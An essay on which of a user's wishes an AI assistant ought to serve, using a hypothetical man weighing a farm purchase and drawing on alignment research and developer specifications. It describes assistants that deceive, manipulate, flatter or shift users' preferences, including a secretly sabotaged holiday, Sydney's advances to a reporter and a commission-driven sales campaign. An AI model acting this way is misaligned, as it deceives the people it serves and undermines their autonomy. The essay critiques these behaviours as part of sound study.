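In principle, a simulation could predict participants' answers more accurately than the participants repeat them, without having any information that they lack. If a man answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random, his answers on two occasions will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always answered "yes" would match him 80% of the time.

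A simulation may also score well just by knowing what people in general are like. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore separately measures how well a simulation reproduces one person's pattern of answers across many questions and how well it tracks the differences between people on a single question. Predicting that Daniel prefers holidays to tax returns would help a simulation of him on the first measure, even though almost everyone shares that preference.

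Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with somebody else. Simulations based on interviews and questionnaires predicted these choices no more accurately than simulations based on age, gender and similar facts, and both kinds made choices closer to pure money-making than people did. What people said about themselves predicted their other answers well, but not what they did when money was at stake.

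The scoring treats whatever a person says as correct, as do studies that ask relatives what a patient would choose. If Daniel spent two hours telling the interviewer about his love of the land, the simulation would probably answer that he wants a farm. If he were deceiving himself, the simulation would repeat his mistake and still be scored as correct. His friend could have learned as much by asking him, and might also have noticed that he changed the subject when the allotment came up.

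## Which wishes an aligned AI should serve

Even if an assistant could predict everything Daniel would say and do, its developers would still have to decide which of his wishes it should act on. On a Sunday in April, after his miserable winter, Daniel tells an AI assistant to email his resignation to his manager and pay the deposit on a smallholding. The assistant can do both, and it also has access to his lease, his bank account and the unhappy messages he wrote from the farm in January.

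The assistant could serve at least five things, and each would lead it to do something different that evening:

| What the assistant serves | What it does on Sunday |
|---|---|
| His instruction | It sends the email and pays the deposit. |
| His revealed preference | It leaves his job alone, because he has gone to the office for years, and finds him more goat videos. |
| His informed desire | It estimates what he would want if he knew all about the farm, and acts on the estimate. |
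| What he would endorse on reflection | It shows him his January messages, asks him again on Wednesday and does what he says then. |
| His good as others see it | It works out what sensible people would think best for him, and steers him towards it. |

The five usually agree. If Daniel asks when the last train leaves, the AI should tell him. They disagree over decisions that are large, hard to undo and tied to how he sees himself.

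### The case for and against each

There are good reasons for an assistant to obey Daniel. He will live with the result, he knows things about himself that he has never typed, and he can predict what an obedient assistant will do. If he had to persuade his own software before he could resign, he would lose some control over his life. But people leave things out of their instructions. Suppose Daniel has forgotten that he will lose his annual bonus, worth a month's pay, if he resigns before it arrives on Friday. An assistant that followed only his literal instructions would send the resignation email anyway.

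An assistant that relied on revealed preference would protect Daniel from that mistake, and perhaps from the bigger one of taking his talk about farms too seriously. In more than a year of such talk, he has bought little besides a pair of boots. The assistant could also learn thousands of small things from his choices, such as how long he likes his emails, without pestering him. But many different wishes could explain the same choices, and an assistant that mistook his habits for his wishes would help him keep the habits he most wants to break. The problem grows once the assistant makes some of the choices itself. If it books his holidays near farms, it may later treat those bookings as evidence that he likes to holiday there.

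The idea of informed desire is most appealing when a single fact would change what someone wants, such as the fact that the well is dry. It is much less clear what Daniel would say if he understood thirty years of farming. An assistant that acted on its own estimate of his answer would be replacing his judgment with a guess he couldn't check. The claim "You would agree if you knew what I know" is about as hard to refute as a friend's charge of self-deception. If the assistant finds out that the well is dry, it would do better just to tell him.

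Waiting for Daniel to endorse a wish on reflection leaves the decision to him, but lets him make it in better conditions than on a Sunday night. However, somebody has to arrange the reflection, and the order in which the assistant shows him things may affect what he decides. He may give up the farm if he sees his January messages first, but not if he starts with a photograph of the one bright morning in March. The idea of reflection doesn't specify which he should see first, or how much reflection is enough. Another buyer may also take the smallholding by Wednesday. And if Daniel is deceiving himself, he could reflect for a month and end up more convinced.

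Almost everybody sometimes accepts serving Daniel's good as others see it, though it sounds the least respectful of the five. If he had slept two hours a night all week and wanted to give his savings to a stranger, a decent friend would try to delay him. But other people disagree about what is good for him, some of them have an interest in the answer, and overruling an adult for his own good takes more than a hunch. An assistant's bias can also affect far more people than a friend's. If an assistant with millions of users were biased against farming, it could make that way of life rarer without anybody noticing.

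### When one person wants several things

These targets are easiest to apply to someone whose wishes don't conflict. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit argues that people's wishes usually do conflict, and that most alignment proposals ignore this. Alignment is a relation between an AI system and a person, so we can also ask whether a person is aligned with themselves. Under most definitions, the answer is either no or unclear.

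In Kulveit's simple model, a person has several parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what that process produces, what each part wants, or what a better process would produce.

An AI assistant could go wrong when you ask it to help you be more productive at work. You would probably work more, at least for a while, if you stopped caring about your friends, family, sport and art. A capable assistant may recognize that you wouldn't want this, but if it serves only the request, it will try to make you stop caring about them.

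In the other case, you ask for a nice place to go on holiday with your partner. The assistant simulates years of your inner arguments and concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, and that you would leave if you thought about it enough. Trying to serve the parts of you in those arguments, it betrays your request and books somewhere horrible, to start a quarrel that will end the relationship.

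Much of what is disturbing about the holiday is the deception. The assistant could have booked somewhere nice and, if it had to raise the matter at all, asked how things were going at home. The example would be less sinister if the assistant were honest, but it would still have to decide which wish to serve.

Nor would a complete list of someone's wishes. Suppose Daniel has three that matter here, and each gives his options a score out of ten:

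| | Buy the farm | Change nothing | Four-day week and an allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to be outdoors | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wish for security | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Wish for company | 1 | 7 | 6 |

If the strongest single wish decides, Daniel buys the farm. If each wish gets one vote, he changes nothing, by two votes to one. If he adds up the scores, he takes the four-day week, which scores 17, against 15 for changing nothing and 11 for the farm. The three rules use the same wishes but give different answers about what he wants.

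Kulveit considers several ways to settle conflicts among a person's wishes. People could say how they want this done, but those preferences may conflict too. They could deliberate for thousands of years under an AI system's protection, but that system would already have to be very well aligned. Andrew Critch proved a theorem about policies that can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Over time, such a policy tends to favour whichever party best predicts what will happen. If the part of Daniel that loves the outdoors is very bad at forecasting farm incomes, the policy would gradually stop counting its wishes. Kulveit calls this "somewhat cruel", which seems fair, since bad forecasts don't make a wish matter less.

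Kulveit also discusses a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot, known as Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Presumably he wanted to stay with his wife, but he also wanted a shocking story, and he got one. It may be too kind to the chatbot to say that it served his wish for a story, but whether it did what he wanted depends on which of his wishes is considered.

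### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people *would* want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. "Extrapolated" means that the AI works out what people would wish for under those conditions, and "coherent" means that it acts where those wishes would agree. Yudkowsky meant the proposal to cover humanity as a whole, but the idea is easier to examine with one person.

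To extrapolate Daniel, a programmer would have to settle at least these matters:

1. What Daniel learns, and in what order.
2. How each thing he learns changes him, including what he then wants to learn next.
3. When to stop.
4. What to do if different routes lead to different Daniels.

The order in which Daniel learns things could greatly affect what life he wants, even if he ends up knowing the same facts. If he first learned to milk and came to love the animals, he might think the low income worth bearing. If he first learned about the income, he might never care about milking.

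Kulveit thinks Yudkowsky is addressing the right problem, but asks what the proposal means "in the language of training objectives, loss functions and code". A defender could reply that an ideal can be useful before anyone has a procedure for reaching it. This ideal already gives us a reason not to freeze today's opinions in place, or buy a man a farm with a dry well. That reply is good for easy cases, but in hard ones we would need to know what the extrapolated Daniel thinks, and we can't ask him.

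### What developers ask of their models

Companies that sell assistants have had to give some answer without waiting for a complete theory. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, which it also uses in training them. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things that Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. For Daniel's resignation, they might come to this:

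- **Immediate desires.** He wants an email to his manager. Claude should read the request neither too literally nor too liberally.
- **Final goals.** He presumably wants to leave on good terms and with his money, so Claude should mention the bonus.
- **Background standards.** He would expect the email to be polite, though he might never think to say so.
- **Autonomy.** The job is his to leave. Claude can voice concerns but should respect his decision.
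- **Wellbeing.** His long-term flourishing counts, and not just what he wants tonight.

Anthropic therefore leaves Claude to weigh several targets instead of choosing one for it. This lets Claude treat a birthday poem and a mortgage differently. It also makes Claude harder to predict, which Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge as a drawback of relying on judgment.

They warn Claude not to make "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants". Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they also count needless questions about simple tasks as a fault. If someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. So the assistant that booked the horrible holiday would have broken the rule about assumptions as well as the rules about honesty.

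Askell and Carlsmith use endorsement on reflection more narrowly in the document, to decide when people may depend on Claude. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, the same help could be bad for them. On reflection, Daniel would probably be happy to rely on Claude for his budget, but less happy to talk to it every Thursday instead of playing football.

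OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and more guidance on relating to teenagers. The guidance on premises would apply if Daniel said that a smallholding like this one always pays for itself.

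In September 2025, OpenAI added principles that apply more directly to Daniel's case. Under these, an assistant that acts in the world should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible steps, and disclose any that can't be undone. An assistant following them would tell Daniel before paying the deposit if it was non-refundable.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on supporting people's ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. Daniel couldn't switch it off by telling the assistant that it understands him better than his friends do. Although most people would probably agree with OpenAI's view of what is good for people, the section puts that view (the fifth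 target) above what a user asks for (the first).

Both documents describe how AI models are meant to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

### When the assistant changes the want

An assistant that Daniel talks to every evening could change his wishes, which have so far stayed the same while it decided which to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

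It is already hard to say which version of Alice the AI should obey, and training it to maximize her future satisfaction would add another problem. The AI might learn that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly without guilt and be truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

AI researchers usually model a task with a fixed score, R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes

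R_θ(s, a, s′)

so the same action can score well with one θ and badly with another. The AI's actions can also change θ. Before anyone can add up the scores and look for the best plan, they have to choose whose scores to add.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and for Bob the believer each further one scores 100. If the system counts the score that Bob would give at the time, then n rounds of conspiracy theories are worth

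−100 + 100(n − 1)

This is 0 after two rounds and 100 after three. Converting him is the best plan by this measure over any period longer than two rounds.

We can't determine from the mathematics alone what is wrong with a system that influences someone toward conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems welcome. If the system led the person to Handel instead, it would resemble a friend who lent them a CD.

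It doesn't solve the problem to count only the person's original wishes. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, dreams of being a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that scored everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment and found a fault in each:

| Notion | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
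|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please. |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence will do if the person ends up approving. |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The system can lock in old wishes, or make Derek a poet. |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on their natural course, and Derek may still become a poet. |
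| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their wishes develop | Often the AI can do almost nothing. |
| Myopic | The person's at the next moment only | The AI is less capable, and may still serve clickbait. |
| Privileged | Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that version. |
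| Unambiguous benefit | Every version's, and each must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies. |

The last notion, Carroll and colleagues' own ParetoUD, is the safest. But it would have the same trouble with Daniel's wishes for the outdoors, security and company. Any change from his present life leaves at least one of them less fulfilled, so an assistant that could make only changes that set back none of them would leave everything as it is.

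Changing how far ahead the system plans isn't a reliable remedy either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone, but it may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it can also gain from influencing people slowly.

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems resemble some of the faulty notions. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the real-time notion. Many chatbots come close to the final notion, because developers train them on ratings that people give after reading a reply, and people can rate a reply highly because it flatters them or hides something from them.

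Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, which show that each notion of alignment can fail but not how often it would. Their scores also can't easily represent a dislike of being influenced. Bob might object to a machine making him a conspiracy theorist, as well as to being one. A model that could score the change itself might be able to distinguish influence toward conspiracy theories from influence toward Handel. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved these problems.

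### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran build on this model. They assume that AI systems will change what people want whatever developers do, and propose five limits on how:

- The system shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments.
- At the end, the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
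- The system shouldn't move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It shouldn't increase the factual errors on which the person's wants depend.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The last of these suits Daniel well. An assistant that was unsure about him would suggest unpaid leave before resignation, and renting before buying.

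The limit on moving preferences is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose we could measure how much Daniel wants the farm on a 100-point scale, and compare him with a Daniel who never used the assistant. If the gap between them grows by 2 points a week, then over ten weeks the gaps add up to

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 20 = 110

With a total budget of 100, the assistant would break the limit in the tenth week. Kanwal and Tran add a second cap meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap in any one week.

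Nobody can observe what Daniel would be like if he had never used the assistant, so developers would have to estimate it from similar people. A good teacher might also exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that an educational system's influence could be compared with a human tutor's. They don't specify how large the budget should be.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that assistants could also change people too little. In their model, circumstances change and people's values need to change with them. Each assistant builds a picture of its user's values from the past, and its influence pulls the user back towards that picture. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, the user's values trail behind circumstances by

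v(α + λ) / (λw)

where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how fast the user learns from experience, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and α is how strongly it pulls. With v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, which are the default settings in their simulations, the lag is 0.04 without any pull. At the default pull of 0.1, it is 0.08, or twice as long.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated populations of users with assistants. After an extreme and sudden change in circumstances, strongly influenced users got stuck with outdated values. They kept using their assistants because each assistant still matched its user. In another version of the model, flattery hid any mismatch that did appear, which made it harder for users to update their values.

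These results follow quite directly from the assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past and that every situation has a best set of values, and no real users took part. Still, the risk is easy to recognize. An assistant that remembers Daniel's interest in goats may keep suggesting them after he has lost that interest. Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that update faster, which would help Daniel, but Alice asked hers not to update when she changed her mind about fast food.

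### Approval after manipulation

Kanwal and Tran judge a person's satisfaction by the preferences they have at the end. To see what this could miss, suppose the company behind Daniel's assistant earns a commission on farm sales. All spring, the assistant shows him only smallholders who love the life, hints that his friends are holding him back, and praises him whenever he drops a doubt. He buys the farm. A year later, he sincerely says the assistant was the best thing that ever happened to him.

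If approval afterwards were enough, this assistant would fully meet the standard. It might still break Kanwal and Tran's other limits, because it has changed his preferences a lot and probably left him with false beliefs about how many smallholders give up. But a subtler assistant could stay within the limit on changing preferences and avoid outright errors.

One fix is to ask Daniel beforehand which kinds of influence he would accept. This protects him from the sales campaign, but it also lets him rule out changes he might later be glad of. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot went by what he approved of at the start, it would encourage those patterns.

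Another is to tell Daniel afterwards exactly what the assistant did, including the commission, and ask again whether he approves. His earlier approval meant little if he withdraws it once he knows. Continued approval is better evidence, but not proof, because after a year of such treatment he may just say that he needed the push.

A better test is whether the assistant used legitimate means. Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing someone through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. They allow evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and they count selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception. By this standard, the parade of happy smallholders was wrong even if Daniel now approves of it, while a teacher who wins him over to Handel by playing him Handel has done nothing wrong. Daniel's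 approval can't show that the means were fair, though it would count for something if they were. People will disagree about which means are legitimate, but they can examine what the assistant did without relying on the opinion of the person it influenced.

### Assistants that flatter

An assistant can mislead people about themselves even when it earns no commission. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

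Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologizing. These are the differences between people who got flattery and people who got criticism:

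| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willing to repair things | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these judgments. The judgments also didn't depend on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed AI less.

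These figures don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's confidence. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after one exchange, not what they did later. The models Cheng and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may flatter more or less. The findings about how flattery affects readers are less likely to be out of date.

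Whether the flattery made people less honest with themselves is a harder question. Someone who hears from an apparently impartial adviser that they were right has some reason to believe it. They may be honest and misinformed. But a flatterer's agreement is weak evidence. Say that a model sides with 80% of people who are in the right, a figure invented for illustration, and with 51% of those who are in the wrong. Someone who thought there was an even chance that they were right should then move only to

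0.80 / (0.80 + 0.51) ≈ 0.61

Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An adviser that leaves out unwelcome evidence makes it harder to be honest with oneself, even for someone who is willing to hear that evidence.

Participants rated the flattering responses 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company guided by revealed preference or user approval would therefore tend to build an AI that flatters. None of the experiments was about what people want, but Daniel is in a similar position when he types, "I hated the winter, but that was the farmer's fault, wasn't it?" He might get a more useful answer if he described the winter as a friend's and asked what the friend should find out before buying a farm.
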